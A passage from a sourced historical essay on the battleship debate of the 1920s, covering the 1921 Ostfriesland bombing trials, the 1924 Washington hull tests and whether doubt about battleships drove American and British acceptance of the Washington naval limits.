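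It also shows why one country could not safely give up its battleships while others kept theirs, but it does not show that the world needed battleships. The essay reports that staff colleges in several countries had war-gamed an attack on Hawaii, nearly always with battleships for the attacker and none for the defender, and that the side without battleships always gave up. The essay concedes that if every navy lost its battleships together, relative strength would not change as long as the powers kept to their ratios in other ships. An admiral who fully believed in the battleship could therefore consistently accept a limit on everyone's fleet, but he would have had to fight hard over the ratio and over any chance that another power might cheat.

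### The gun and the bulge

The battleship's purpose was to carry heavy guns. *Colorado*, a new American battleship, could fire forty 16-inch shells in the first three minutes of an action, about 37 tons of metal, at targets up to eighteen miles away. Dropping the same weight would take 56 of the shore-based bombers the essay describes, each carrying 1,500 pounds. Comparing by weight somewhat overstates the gun's advantage, because an armour-piercing shell is nearly all steel, while about half the weight of a demolition bomb is explosive. The essay also cites the three British battlecruisers that blew up at Jutland as proof of what heavy guns could do, but no modern battleship sank there.

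If no weapon except the gun could reliably sink a battleship, the ship with the most and largest guns would win. Much of the technical argument was therefore about keeping battleships afloat. A torpedo that explodes against an ordinary hull can tear open an engine room or a magazine, where ammunition is stored. A bulge on the outside of the hull moves the explosion several feet further out. Naval Gazing's *Underwater Protection Part 2* describes an early type with an outer chamber full of air and an inner one open to the sea. The gases from the explosion expand into the air and lose pressure, while the water behind it slows fragments and spreads the force over a larger area of hull. British experiments later showed that small sealed tubes, which absorbed energy as they crushed, could replace the water. The bulge made the ship slightly slower.

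In 1914 Sir Eustace Tennyson d'Eyncourt, the Royal Navy's chief designer, proposed adding bulges to old cruisers of the *Edgar* class. On 1 January 1915, after torpedo experiments on a target ship, he wrote that the battleship's supremacy over the submarine could "be taken as reestablished". The navy had not yet finished fitting the bulges, so no enemy had tested them.

By November 1920 d'Eyncourt had wartime evidence on bulges, which he set out in a letter to his predecessor, Sir Philip Watts. Watts needed persuading. He had designed the *Queen Elizabeth* class, and the National Maritime Museum's *Papers relating to Underwater Protection and Mines 1914-24* include letters in which he criticised fitting bulges to it. D'Eyncourt compared four ships of the *Edgar* class. *Hawke*, which had no bulges, was torpedoed and sank rapidly with great loss of life. *Edgar*, *Grafton* and *Endymion*,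 which had bulges, all returned to harbour after torpedo hits.

Four ships are a very small sample. If bulges made no difference and one of the four was going to sink, it would have been the *Hawke* a quarter of the time by chance. Where each torpedo struck could easily have mattered as much as the bulge. A summary of the ships' careers, *Edgar Class First Class Protected Cruisers*, lists a torpedo hit on *Grafton* in June 1917 but none on *Edgar* or *Endymion*, so the sample may be even smaller. The ships were also cruisers from the 1890s, and a modern battleship was several times their size.

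Other cases supported the argument for bulges. The U.S. Naval Institute's essay reports that the monitor *Terror*, a bulged vessel of 8,000 tons built to bombard coasts, reached port after three torpedoes hit her. A remotely steered motor boat carrying 500 pounds of explosive struck her sister *Erebus* amidships without starting a leak. The essay adds that many bulged ships were torpedoed during the war and none sank. Gamble also counts the battleship *Marlborough*, torpedoed at Jutland, among the cases that strengthened d'Eyncourt's faith in bulges. But according to *Ship and Shipbuilding*, an encyclopedia article from soon after the war, an armoured bulkhead inside the hull saved her. The article adds that she was the only British battleship of her generation to be torpedoed in the war.

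Taken together, this is decent evidence that a bulged ship could survive one or two torpedoes of the size used in 1918. The bulge could not protect against a mine that exploded under the keel, and it also made the ship too wide for its docks. D'Eyncourt's 1920 design was 112 feet wide, but none of the royal dockyards could take a ship wider than 100 feet.

The essay predicted that torpedoes would stay much the same size, since larger ones would need larger destroyers to carry them. But by the Second World War, Japan had destroyers with 24-inch torpedoes. In October 1939 a German submarine entered Scapa Flow and sank the *Royal Oak*, a battleship with bulges, at her anchorage, as Scott had said a skilled crew could do.

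### The hull of the *Washington*

The treaty gave the US Navy a chance to test a modern hull. *Washington*, a sister of *Colorado*, was 75.9 per cent complete when work on her stopped two days after the signing, according to Cressman's *Washington (Battleship No. 47)* (2016). In November 1924 the navy took her to sea to find out how much damage would sink her.

Engineers set off five charges in the water around the hull, three representing the largest bombs then in use and two the largest torpedoes. Time magazine reported at the time that the bombs weighed 2,000 pounds. A later account in Time said that some of the outer compartments flooded, but the inner hull held and the ship never leaned more than five degrees. Candles on the deck stayed upright and lit. The ship then rode out a three-day gale with no one aboard to pump out water or plug leaks.

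Two aeroplanes also tried to hit the *Washington* from 4,000 feet with 1,440-pound armour-piercing shells that contained no explosive. The first made eight practice runs and missed. The second hit her on its fourth flight, but the shell did not go through the armoured deck. On 25 November the battleship *Texas* opened fire. The *Washington* sank after fourteen hits from 14-inch shells, two and three-quarter hours after the first shot.

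The result strongly favored defenders of the battleship, since underwater explosions had failed to sink the ship and gunfire had succeeded. But the shells hit a ship that five explosions had already damaged, and nobody was aboard to fight the flooding. The trial was also better evidence for the strength of the underwater hull than for that of the deck. Ignoring air resistance, a shell dropped from 12,000 feet would land with about three times the energy of one dropped from 4,000, and the navy admits in its own account that a shell from higher up might have pierced the deck. The ship also carried no ammunition that could have exploded.

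Admiral Edward Eberle, the Chief of Naval Operations, at first wanted to keep the detailed results secret, arguing that no other country was scrapping such a modern ship. Three months later, a board he headed published many of them to support its case for the battleship.

### The special board of 1925

*Navy Lives in the Past* (theleansubmariner, 2025) recounts that the Navy Department appointed Eberle's board in September 1924 to consider how aviation should affect naval policy, and that the board reported on 17 January 1925. The board called the battleship "the element of ultimate force in the fleet", to which every other type contributed. The Joint Board of the Army and Navy had taken the same position after the bombing trials of 1921.

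Its main argument about bombs was that an airman had two bad choices. If he flew high, he would probably miss. A bomb takes 28 seconds to fall from 12,000 feet, and in that time a ship making 21 knots travels almost 1,000 feet. An aiming error of half a degree puts the bomb 100 feet off, about the width of a battleship. In British trials on the old battleship *Agamemnon*, airmen dropped 114 bombs from between 5,000 and 12,000 feet, and all missed. If he flew low, his bomb would be too slow to pierce the deck, and he would be within easy reach of the guns. Gunners had hit cloth targets towed at 4,500 feet in three-quarters of their trials, although a towed target does not dodge or shoot back.

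This was a strong argument against the level bombing of 1925, but it left out attacks that could be accurate because they were made from lower altitudes. A dive bomber releases its bomb at the end of a steep dive, so it can get close while the bomb keeps some of its speed. A torpedo aircraft does not need height, because its weapon strikes below the armour. The U.S. Naval Institute's essay mentions torpedo aircraft and predicts that gunfire would stop them as they came in low over the water.

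The board also reasoned from American geography. No aeroplane could cross the Atlantic or the Pacific with bombs heavy enough to do serious damage, but the board acknowledged that countries with enemies close by were in a completely different situation. Britain was one of these. The board's recommendations gave aviation more prominence than its discussion of the battleship would suggest.

Sims, already retired, attacked the report. In *The Key to Power*, a newspaper account of his views, he predicts that when two fleets meet, the one with the stronger air force will destroy the other's aircraft and then bomb its ships as it pleases. If he was right, carriers would be the fleet's ultimate protection, and battleships would depend on them more than the reverse. Even inside the navy the emphasis was shifting. According to *Modern Battleship*, Rear-Admiral William Moffett, the head of naval aviation,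 still called the battleship the backbone of the fleet in 1926 but described the air force as the most vital of the arms that supported it.

### Beatty's twenty years

Gamble writes that at the Cabinet-level inquiry in the winter of 1920 to 1921, Beatty based his case on the premise that a new battleship would remain the predominant weapon at sea for its whole life, about twenty years.

On the night of 11 November 1940, 21 biplanes from the carrier *Illustrious* attacked the Italian fleet at Taranto and put three battleships out of action with torpedoes. On 7 December 1941, Japanese carrier aircraft sank four American battleships at Pearl Harbor and damaged four more. One of those sunk was *West Virginia*, of the same class as the *Washington*. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, at least seven torpedoes and two bombs hit her, and good damage control kept her from capsizing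 as she sank. She returned to service in 1944. The 1924 trials had given a fair idea of how tough the hull was, but had not tested it against that many torpedoes.

These ships were all in harbour, and a defender of the battleship could still have blamed the surprise. Three days after Pearl Harbor, land-based Japanese aircraft sank the new battleship *Prince of Wales* and the battlecruiser *Repulse* off Malaya. Both were under way and firing back, and *Repulse* had anti-torpedo bulges. The Naval Historical Society of Australia notes that they had no air cover. Their loss showed that a battleship could not go where enemy aircraft were strong unless friendly aircraft went with it. This was consistent with some of what the battleship's defenders had claimed, since Jellicoe had said in 1919 that a capital ship needed aircraft to protect it.

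Beatty was right for almost exactly the period he named, if it is counted from the inquiry. His forecast was slightly less accurate for the ships he wanted to build. A battleship begun in 1921 would have entered service in about 1924 and had about three years of its twenty left when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. *Nelson* and *Rodney*, the ships that Britain actually built, joined the fleet in 1927, about fourteen years before the attack. Battleships remained useful after they stopped being predominant. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, a newer *Washington* wrecked the Japanese battleship *Kirishima* in seven minutes at night in November 1942, with at least nine hits from her 16-inch guns.

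He was partly lucky in his dates, because no two major navies fought each other between 1918 and 1939, so nobody knows what a determined air attack would have done to a battle fleet in 1935. Early in 1926 the U.S. Naval Institute's essay put the useful load of a carrier aircraft at about 500 pounds, too little to disable a battleship. The biplanes at Taranto in 1940 carried torpedoes of about 1,600 pounds. Carrier aircraft became able to disable a battleship sometime between those dates. The essay had said that the battleship would be safe until aircraft could fly ten times as far with ten times the load and bomb as accurately as guns could shoot. Aircraft surpassed the battleship well before they met those conditions, because they only had to fly in from beyond the range of its guns and hit it with a few torpedoes.

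Jellicoe's forecast covered the years to 1936, when the Washington Treaty also expired, and no war had proved him wrong by then. The battleship was probably still the strongest weapon at sea while the treaty lasted. A minister who accepted the limits in 1922 because he thought the battleship was obsolete would have judged too soon, since it did not become obsolete until about 1940.

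## The 1921 bombing tests and the American decision to seek limits

On 21 July 1921 American aircraft sank the *Ostfriesland*, a former German battleship, in deep water off Virginia. Less than four months later Hughes opened the Washington Conference by offering to scrap thirty American capital ships. The sinking did not prompt him to seek a conference, because by that day he had already asked the other powers whether they would attend. The bombing trials could still have made Americans readier to accept what the conference produced, though how far they should have done so depends on the damage the bombs did.

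### Planning the trials

The target ships came from the German fleet that surrendered in 1918. The United States received a battleship, a cruiser, three destroyers and six submarines, and had to destroy or disarm them by 9 August 1921. Captain Alfred Johnson, who commanded the navy's aircraft in the trials, wrote in *The Naval Bombing Experiments Off the Virginia Capes* (1959) that the navy had almost completed its plans in December 1920 and in February invited the army to join. Orr (2021), in *100 Years Later*, credits Mitchell with the initiative. In her account, his testimony to a House committee in January 1921 led to two congressional resolutions that forced the navy to provide targets.

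Johnson resented Mitchell's publicity and had a motive for playing down Mitchell's part. But his version is easier to believe because the navy had to dispose of these ships by August 1921 whatever Mitchell said. The deadline also explains why the trials took place just as the government was arranging a conference.

Nobody had much experience of bombing large warships. According to Johnson, aircraft dropped about 270 bombs on the German battlecruiser *Goeben* during the war while she was aground near the Dardanelles. They hit her three or four times, probably with small bombs, and she later steamed away at 15 knots. In October and November 1920 the US Navy exploded charges on and around the old battleship *Indiana*, at measured distances and depths, but it did not publish the results until Mitchell brought them up before Congress.

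The navy regarded the new trials as an experiment on explosives. It planned to start with small bombs and work up to 2,000-pound ones, the heaviest that aircraft in service could usefully carry, with a board of officers going aboard between attacks to record the damage. Mitchell wanted to attack as he would in war. The Navy Department Library's *The Naval Bombing Experiments* contains minutes of two planning conferences in May 1921. At the first, Captain Watts of the navy objected that a 2,000-pound bomb on the destroyer would "end the thing right there" and deprive the experiment of its value. Mitchell got permission to attack the destroyer in any way he liked, as long as he kept to the agreed bomb weight.

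### What the bombs did to each ship

The best single record of the results is *The Naval Bombing Experiments* (Johnson, 1921), published in October, less than three months after the last attack. The table uses Johnson's figures, with one correction explained below.

| Date | Target | Bombs dropped | Direct hits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 June | Submarine *U-117* | 12 of 163 lb | 2 | Sank in 12 minutes |
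| 29 June | Old battleship *Iowa*, under way | 80 dummies | 2 | No live bombs used |
| 13 July | Destroyer *G-102* | 44 of 25 lb | 21 | Still afloat |
| | | 44 of 300 lb | 3 | Sank |
| 18 July | Light cruiser *Frankfurt* | 24 of 250 lb | 5 | Still afloat |
| | | 29 of 500 lb | 2 | Still afloat |
| | | 7 of 520 lb | 3 | Still afloat |
| | | 14 of 600 lb | 2 | Sank |
| 20 July | Battleship *Ostfriesland* | 33 of 250 lb | 8 | Still afloat |
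| | | 8 of 550 lb | 4 | Still afloat |
| | | 11 of 600 lb | 1 | Afloat and leaking |
| 21 July | *Ostfriesland* | 5 of 1,100 lb | 3 | Settling by the stern |
| | | 7 of 2,000 lb | 0 | Sank |

Three aircraft attacked the *U-117* from 1,200 feet. Their bombs hit her and fell on both sides of her, and Johnson saw no need for heavier bombs against a submarine.

Mitchell used the destroyer to demonstrate his own tactics. Fighters attacked first from about 200 feet, with 25-pound bombs that in war would have targeted the anti-aircraft gunners. Naval Gazing's *Billy Mitchell and the Ostfriesland Part 2* (2019) points out that aircraft flying so low would have been easy targets for those gunners. Martin bombers followed with 300-pound bombs. Naval Gazing attributes the sinking to three direct hits, and Johnson to the combined effect of bombs bursting in the water. The observers did not examine the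 ship before she sank, so there is little evidence to show which explanation is right.

Aircraft dropped 74 bombs on the *Frankfurt*, a total also given in the navy's chronology, *United States Naval Aviation 1910-1995*. Five of the first 24 hit her, but none exploded. Bombs of this size generally did damage within about 30 feet, and one fairly heavy deck was enough to stop them. She began to settle after a 600-pound bomb fell in the water alongside.

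The *Iowa* trial was the only one in which the target moved, and the only one in which airmen had to find it. The radio-controlled ship was somewhere along 220 nautical miles of coast, between 50 and 100 miles out, an area of about 11,000 square nautical miles. An army airship sighted her in about two hours. Thirteen seaplanes then converged on her, guided by radio, and bombed from 4,000 feet while she zigzagged at about six knots. Naval Gazing gives 85 bombs and Johnson 80. Johnson commanded the aircraft and wrote within months, so 80 is the safer number, though the difference hardly affects the hit rate.

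Critics emphasized this poor score. Johnson replied that 15 of the bombs, or 19 per cent, would have fallen within the outline of the larger *Ostfriesland* if she had been in the *Iowa*'s position. This is plausible, because the airmen had aimed too far ahead of a slow ship and most of the misses fell around the bow. But a battleship in action would have been moving at least three times as fast and firing her guns.

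### The sinking of the *Ostfriesland*

The first bombs on 20 July were supposed to be armour-piercing ones made from 14-inch shells. Naval Gazing's *Billy Mitchell and the Ostfriesland Part 3* (2019) explains that they had to fall from a height to gain enough speed, but the clouds were too low, so the navy cancelled this part of the trial. The aircraft dropped 52 ordinary bombs instead. Inspectors found little serious damage from the 13 direct hits, though one 600-pound bomb had blown a hole in the forecastle and disabled two ammunition hoists. Bombs that fell close to the ship, however, had opened leaks below the waterline, and water spread through the hull during the night. By morning, according to Johnson, she was three feet deeper at the stern and leaning five degrees to port.

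Three army bombs hit her that morning without doing vital damage, and two more fell near her. By noon the stern was down five feet, and inspectors in the engine room found bulkheads about to give way. Johnson's article gives the bombs' weight as 100 pounds, which must be a mistake. Elsewhere in it he mentions direct hits by bombs of up to 1,000 pounds, and no other attack he lists used bombs that large. The May minutes record the army's decision to use 1,100-pound bombs instead of 1,000-pound ones, and Naval Gazing also gives the weight as 1,100 pounds.

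The plan allowed the navy to drop three 2,000-pound bombs, followed by three from the army. Mitchell sent his own bombers in first, ordered them to continue until they had scored two hits, and told the pilots to aim for the water beside the hull. Orr counts six bombs. The navy's chronology lists eleven heavy bombs for the whole day, which also leaves six for this attack. But Johnson counts seven, and Orr herself lists seven aircraft, six Martins and a Handley Page. Johnson's figure is better because he was directing the aircraft from a ship near the target. The lower count may leave out a bomb that fell when the *Ostfriesland* was already going under.

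None of the seven bombs hit the ship squarely. Three exploded close enough to do extensive damage, the worst of them under the port side near the stern. She rolled over and sank 22 minutes after the first bomb fell. Aviation Week (1921) gave the time as 14 minutes in its headline, and Naval Gazing gives 12 minutes from the first bomb that touched her, so the accounts probably measure from different bombs.

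Over two days the airmen dropped 64 bombs weighing nearly 39,000 pounds in total. Sixteen, or 25 per cent, were direct hits, ten times the rate against the slowly moving *Iowa*.

### Why near misses sank her

A bomb that bursts on an open deck wastes most of its force, because the gases expand upwards into the air. Water is heavy and hardly compresses, so an underwater explosion beside the hull drives much of its force into the plates. Johnson compared such a near miss to a mine of the same size exploding in the same place. The bomb needs a short-delay fuse so that it goes off below the surface.

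To do comparable harm, a bomb had to get through the armoured deck before it exploded, which required speed and a thick casing. Johnson calculated that a 1,000-pound bomb dropped from 4,000 feet would land at about 500 feet per second, and that it would need to fall 30,000 feet or more to reach its maximum of about 1,100. The attacks on the German ships came from about half the height used against the *Iowa*. A bomb dropped from 2,000 feet would land at only about 360 feet per second. Most of the bombs also had thin cases, to leave room for explosive, and were likely to break up on armour before a delayed fuse could set them off.

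The *Ostfriesland*'s deck armour was not especially thick. An officer at the May conference gave it as 2 3/16 inches, and close to 3 inches aft. Mitchell thought the armour-piercing bombs could penetrate about 3 inches, so a few dropped from high up might have entered the ship. Nobody found out, because the trial was cancelled. Nobody learned what a 2,000-pound bomb would do to a deck either, because none hit.

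Mitchell knew before the trials that near misses could damage a ship. At fleet exercises early in 1921, a 100-pound bomb had exploded fairly close to the minesweeper *Sandpiper*, and the shock had travelled through her water pipes and damaged the condenser. Johnson told Mitchell about the damage, and they agreed that bombs in the water would probably do more harm to the German ships than direct hits.

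It is harder to say how a battleship with a crew would have fared. The *Ostfriesland* had struck a mine on the way home from Jutland and returned to service two months later. In 1921 she had no one aboard to pump, shut doors or shore up bulkheads, and men from the tug that towed her out had searched her for souvenirs and left most of the watertight doors open. According to Naval Gazing, a competent crew would easily have contained the first day's damage and would most likely have survived the second day too. The first claim is easy to accept, but the second is more of a guess, because three very large explosions opened the hull within a few minutes, and a 2,000-pound bomb carried far more explosive than a 1916 mine.

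According to the Shannon News' *Air and Sea Power* (1921), American experts thought it practically impossible to build a hull that could withstand such explosions. But the *Ostfriesland* dated from 1911 and lacked the underwater protection of the newest American battleships. After trials on one of those newer hulls in 1924, the naval board of 1925 declared that explosions alongside did not seriously endanger a modern ship, Time reported.

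### Was it a fair trial?

The officers who inspected the ships listed the advantages the bombers had. Every target except the *Iowa* was at anchor. The ships had no crews, anti-aircraft fire or fighters to protect them. Destroyers seven miles apart marked the route from the airfield. The navy held the tests in good summer weather, waiting for it when necessary, and the aircraft bombed from very low altitudes.

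Mitchell also had complaints, many of which he raised at the May conferences. The targets lay 60 or 70 miles out, and a bomber that came down in the sea would cost $60,000 or $70,000 to replace, well above the $44,000 in the newspaper comparison of bombers with a battleship. He suggested a place off Cape Hatteras with deep water only 30 miles from shore. The navy answered that this would require a second airfield and that 100 fathoms was too deep to anchor a target. It refused to let him use torpedoes, prescribed the size of the bombs, stopped the attacks for inspections and put his aircraft under naval command. He disliked starting the trials without having dropped any practice bombs on a ship. According to Orr, he also argued that a battleship in war would be full of ammunition and fuel, which bombs could set off.

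According to Johnson's history and the May minutes, the army asked for permission to make at least two hits with the heaviest bombs, and the navy agreed. Orr mistakenly describes this as a restriction, writing that the navy forbade more than two such hits.

Some of the remaining complaints were justified, especially about torpedoes, which sank most of the battleships that aircraft destroyed in the next war. But the restrictions mainly made the work slower and more dangerous for the crews. The inspections, which annoyed Mitchell most, even helped him, because they gave water a night to spread through a ship with open doors. The conditions that favored the bombers directly affected whether bombs would hit and whether the damage would be fatal. The trials were therefore far too favorable to the bomber to show how a fleet at sea would fare, but they were a fair test of whether aircraft could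 carry enough explosive to sink a dreadnought, which many people had doubted. Josephus Daniels, Secretary of the Navy until March 1921, had offered to stand bareheaded on a battleship's deck while Mitchell tried to hit it.

### Two boards and one set of facts

The observers listed the bombers' advantages but then set them aside. Johnson quotes their finding that the trials had convinced them that "the airplane is a powerful weapon of offense", though his article attributes it to a "Board of Governors", apparently another misprint, for the Board of Observers. Regardless of any objections to the conditions, aircraft with bombs alone had sunk every ship that they attacked with live bombs, from submarine to battleship.

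The Joint Board of the Army and Navy, which had to advise on policy, consisted of three senior officers from each service when it approved the plans in December 1920. None came from the air services. Its report, which the Army and Navy Joint Board's *Report of Joint Board on results of aviation and ordnance tests* (1926) reprints in five pages, reached the newspapers in August 1921. JFK+50's *Do Not Prove the Battleship Is Obsolete* (2021) quotes its main conclusions. The board accepted that the projectiles had been "superior to the defensive features" of the ships attacked. It denied that this proved the battleship obsolete, and added that darkness, fog and bad weather would greatly hinder aircraft searching for a fleet. It still considered the battleship the "backbone of the fleet", a phrase cited in a Royal Australian Air Force summary of the affair. According to the New Zealand Times'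 *Battleship Supreme* (1921), the board also called for developing the air services as an essential supplement.

The two findings are consistent. The observers described what happened to stationary, empty ships once enough bombs fell near them. The Joint Board was considering fleets at sea, for which the only evidence was two hits on the *Iowa*. It could justifiably say that the battleship had not been proved obsolete. But its confidence in the battleship as the backbone of the fleet could not rest on these trials, because they did not test a battleship's defences against aircraft or any of its other capabilities.

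Johnson gave the best practical reason for the board's caution. Aircraft heavy enough to carry dangerous bombs could not yet operate from carriers, and the American fleet had no carriers, so for the time being bombers posed little threat to ships more than about 200 miles from land. He accepted that bombers could sink ships inside that distance and might largely replace coastal forts. This was quite close to Mitchell's claim about coastal defence, but Johnson was far less willing to extend it to the oceans.

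Each group drew the conclusion it wanted from the sinking. In the Press' *Bombs and Battleships* (1921), Major-General Charles Menoher, chief of the Air Service, said the real lesson was that a bomb can sink a battleship. Naval officers told the same newspaper that everybody already knew this, and that in war, with the latest protective tactics, the ship would have survived almost unharmed. General John Pershing, Army Chief of Staff, hoped no one would think the trials conclusive for modern battleships. Mitchell's own report, which disagreed sharply with the official one, leaked to the *New York Times*. Menoher resigned because he could not control Mitchell.

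The Joint Board's report attracted interest abroad but was perhaps not seen as very urgent. Hansard (1922) records that in May 1922, three months after the treaty, Viscount Curzon asked the Admiralty to publish it in Britain. Amery thought the printing too expensive and offered typed copies to any member who wrote to him.

### The conference came first

Aircraft sank the *Ostfriesland* in the middle of a political process that had begun in the winter.

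| 1921 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late January | Senator William Borah proposes a six-month pause in building |
| February | The General Board opposes the pause |
| 24 February | Senator William King signs a minority report in favour of cutting the programme |
| 25 May | The Senate votes 74 to nil for a naval conference |
| 21 June | The bombing trials begin |
| 8 July | Hughes sounds out the other governments |
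| 12 July | President Warren Harding signs the conference request into law |
| 21 July | The *Ostfriesland* sinks |
| 11 August | Hughes sends formal invitations |
| 19 August | News agencies report the Joint Board's conclusion |
| 12 November | The conference opens |

Borah, a Republican from Idaho, was the leading advocate of naval limits in Congress. He first called for an agreement with Britain and Japan in December 1920, but his proposal of January 1921 directly raised the question of the battleship's future. It would have stopped work on the building programme for six months while experts determined, from the experience of the war, which types of ship the country needed. Borah told the Senate that finishing the capital ships alone would cost $640 million, according to the Auckland Star's *Naval Holiday Unlikely* (1921). He said the country could either seek an international agreement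 or build a navy able to defend it against any group of enemies, and that if it chose to build, it should decide at once what kind of navy it needed. A pause starting in February would have lasted until about the time of the bombing tests.

Daniels referred the idea to the General Board, the senior officers who advised him on ships and policy. Aviation Week noted that he sent their special report to the Senate in February. The board considered a pause neither necessary nor advisable. Like Jellicoe, its members relied on the capital ship's record against earlier weapons, and they thought it very unwise to change course on "mere theories" about untried ones. They also remarked that it was easy to lay a bomb on a deck and explode it from a safe place, presumably in reply to people who cited the *Indiana*. The majority of the Senate's naval committee agreed with the board.

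King, a Democrat from Utah, did not. In *Sen. King Opposes More Battleships*, a newspaper summary of his minority report, he accuses the General Board of "slavish adherence to the past" and of ignoring how aircraft and submarines would probably develop. He also argued that continued building would put great obstacles in the way of an international agreement. He recommended finishing five battleships and one battlecruiser of the 1916 programme and suspending work on eleven other large ships. (These figures add up to seventeen, one more than the number of capital ships in the programme.)

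Senator King's report is the clearest American example of a call to stop building that rested partly on doubts about the battleship. But he was in the minority, and even he would have finished six of the sixteen ships. The treaty let the United States complete only three of them as battleships. Doubt about the battleship does not easily explain why the negotiators at Washington cut the programme more deeply than King had suggested a year earlier.

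The Senate never ordered the pause, but in May it voted unanimously for Borah's other idea, an amendment asking the president to invite Britain and Japan to a conference on reducing naval spending and building. The House agreed in June by 330 votes to 4. The amendment was part of a naval bill that also funded further building. If most members of Congress had thought the new battleships useless, they could have refused the money without consulting any other country. Instead they funded the ships and asked for an agreement, as legislators would if they disliked the expense but did not want to fall behind other navies.

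The same law created a Bureau of Aeronautics in the navy. The navy's chronology dates this to 12 July, nine days before the *Ostfriesland* sank, although Orr describes it as part of the aftermath of the trial. Harding had supported such a bureau since April. Congress and the president had again acted before the sinking could influence them, though Mitchell's campaign for a separate air force had certainly drawn their attention to aviation.

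Harding had been slower to seek limits. In January, as president-elect, he wrote that he would like to reduce armaments but that the country must maintain its navy as long as the country needed defending. By July he had to answer a nearly unanimous Congress. Britain's alliance with Japan was also due for renewal. That month the British government suggested a conference on the Pacific and East Asia. Hughes had already decided to ask London, Tokyo, Paris and Rome whether they would attend a conference on armaments, and he combined the two subjects.

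The trials therefore came too late to cause the conference. Even the attack on the *U-117* took place four weeks after the Senate's vote. Mitchell's testimony and the *Indiana* experiments came early enough to have some influence, and they probably led to more serious consideration of Borah's January proposal, but that proposal failed.

### Hughes's plan and its reception

After the sinking, the government still had to decide how much to offer. In the autumn, Hughes asked the General Board for a plan. Its first proposals would have let the United States and Britain each keep roughly a million tons of capital ships, nearly twice the eventual ceiling, and would have let most or all of the 1916 programme go ahead. Hughes thought this was no limit at all. He worked out a different scheme with Theodore Roosevelt Jr., the Assistant Secretary of the Navy, and two naval officers, Admiral Robert Coontz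 and Captain William Pratt. Their scheme would stop construction and base the ratio on the fleets the powers already had.

Hughes proposed that the United States scrap thirty capital ships, fifteen old and fifteen under construction. He told the conference that the country had already spent more than $330 million on the unfinished ones, and he presented the loss as a sacrifice that America would make if the others did their part. He also proposed to measure a navy's general strength by its capital-ship tonnage. Neither choice suggests that he thought bombers had made these ships worthless. A sceptic might have chosen the same measure because large ships are easy to count, but he would have struggled to get much in exchange for them if the other governments shared his opinion.

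Doubt about the battleship could have helped Hughes indirectly. The General Board had dismissed new weapons as theories in February, but by August the country had seen photographs of a dreadnought rolling over. Johnson recalled that the public was tired of war and taxes and ready to believe that aircraft offered a cheap and easy defence. Newspapers ridiculed the Joint Board for standing by the battleship. After that, naval officers who opposed Hughes's cuts would have struggled to get a sympathetic hearing, and people who thought battleships vulnerable had less reason to regret losing the unfinished ones.

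Evidence from the months before the conference supports this only modestly. According to Aviation Week, senators cited the trials in August as proof that battleships were vulnerable, but they wanted more spending on aircraft and carriers. Their argument would have made battleships easier to give up, but it was about how to defend the country, not about a treaty.

Borah continued to argue from expense and the danger of war. The extracts published as Borah (1921), in *William E. Borah on the Necessity for Naval Disarmament, September 1921*, contain nothing about the bombing, although he wrote two months after it. He complained that the victors were spending their wealth on navies while Germany, having lost its fleet, could put everything into industry. He wanted disarmament to come before the settlement of disputes in the Pacific because he believed that naval competition itself produced "suspicion,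 fear, hatred, war". That argument applies whether or not bombers can sink battleships, and naval rivalry is more dangerous when both sides believe their ships are effective.

The treaty allowed thicker decks and bulges, which fits the lessons of the *Ostfriesland* rather well. The Senate had asked for the conference by 74 votes to nil before the trials began, so there was never much opposition for the trials to overcome. It approved the treaty on 29 March 1922 by 74 votes to 1. The trials may have reassured some senators, since voting to scrap ships is harder than voting to hold a conference.

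## Whether doubt led the British Cabinet to accept limits

Borah wanted a pause in building while experts studied the battleship. The US Senate never ordered one, but the British Cabinet ordered something very like it in December 1920. The papers of the Bonar Law inquiry are therefore the best place to look for ministers who had lost faith in the battleship, and Gamble bases much of his argument on them.

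### The Admiralty's bill

In August 1920 the Admiralty told the Cabinet what the eight capital ships that Beatty wanted would cost. With a minelayer, work on aircraft carriers, smaller vessels and a floating dock, the programme came to £84.5 million, spread over about five years. That was also the original budget for the entire navy in 1920-21. According to Gamble, ministers noted only that they had made no commitment to spend anything. On 22 November the Admiralty tried again, with a forecast of the three largest fleets in 1924-25:

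| Capital ships | Britain | United States | Japan | Britain with the programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed after Jutland, over 40,000 tons | 1 | 12 | 8 | 9 |
| At least 30,000 tons, guns of 14 inches or more | 13 | 11 | 4 | 13 |
| At least 25,000 tons, smaller guns | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Even if the yards started at once, the Admiralty expected Britain to fall below the one-power standard from 1923 to 1925.

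The Treasury had just written its own paper. Austen Chamberlain, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, wanted to spend £135 million in a normal year on the army, navy and air force combined, but they were costing £255 million in 1920-21. On 29 November the Cabinet's Finance Committee asked the Treasury to draw up cuts of at least £100 million.

David Lloyd George, the Prime Minister, gave the committee his answer on 7 December. It met in Bonar Law's room at the House of Commons, with nobody from the armed services present. He began with the country's debts and said that only the armed services could yield large savings. Then he questioned whether the war supported the Admiralty's claims for the capital ship, and proposed an inquiry into the merits of big and small ships. Britain would meanwhile repeat its commitment to the one-power standard. He expected this to satisfy the public, and he thought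 the Americans would probably delay their programme until they knew what Britain had decided. The full Cabinet agreed the next day and put off any decision on new ships.

The idea may not have been his, since Archibald Hurd, the naval correspondent of the *Daily Telegraph*, had sent a similar proposal to Sir Maurice Hankey, the Cabinet Secretary, and had suggested that an inquiry might slow American and Japanese building.

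Hansard (1920) records that Viscount Curzon asked in the Commons on 9 December whether the government could set up an expert committee on shipbuilding policy. Lloyd George announced the investigation to the House on 13 December, according to the Hawera & Normanby Star's *British Navy* (1920). He had proposed it in private three days before *The Times* printed the first of Hall's articles, though newspaper readers could easily have taken the announcement for a surrender to public pressure. The earlier attacks on the battleship may have encouraged him and certainly made his proposal easier to defend.

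On 14 December he took it to the Committee of Imperial Defence, where ministers and service chiefs planned strategy. He said that Japan and the United States had the only other formidable navies, and that Britain could not fight the Americans. Beatty replied that Britain could make do with nine of the newest capital ships to America's twelve, because British designs were better. Bonar Law preferred to accept some risk and look for a diplomatic way out. At the same meeting, the committee agreed to ask the British ambassador in Washington about the prospects for limiting armaments. Ministers were therefore exploring limits before the inquiry had heard any witnesses.

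### Six members and fourteen witnesses

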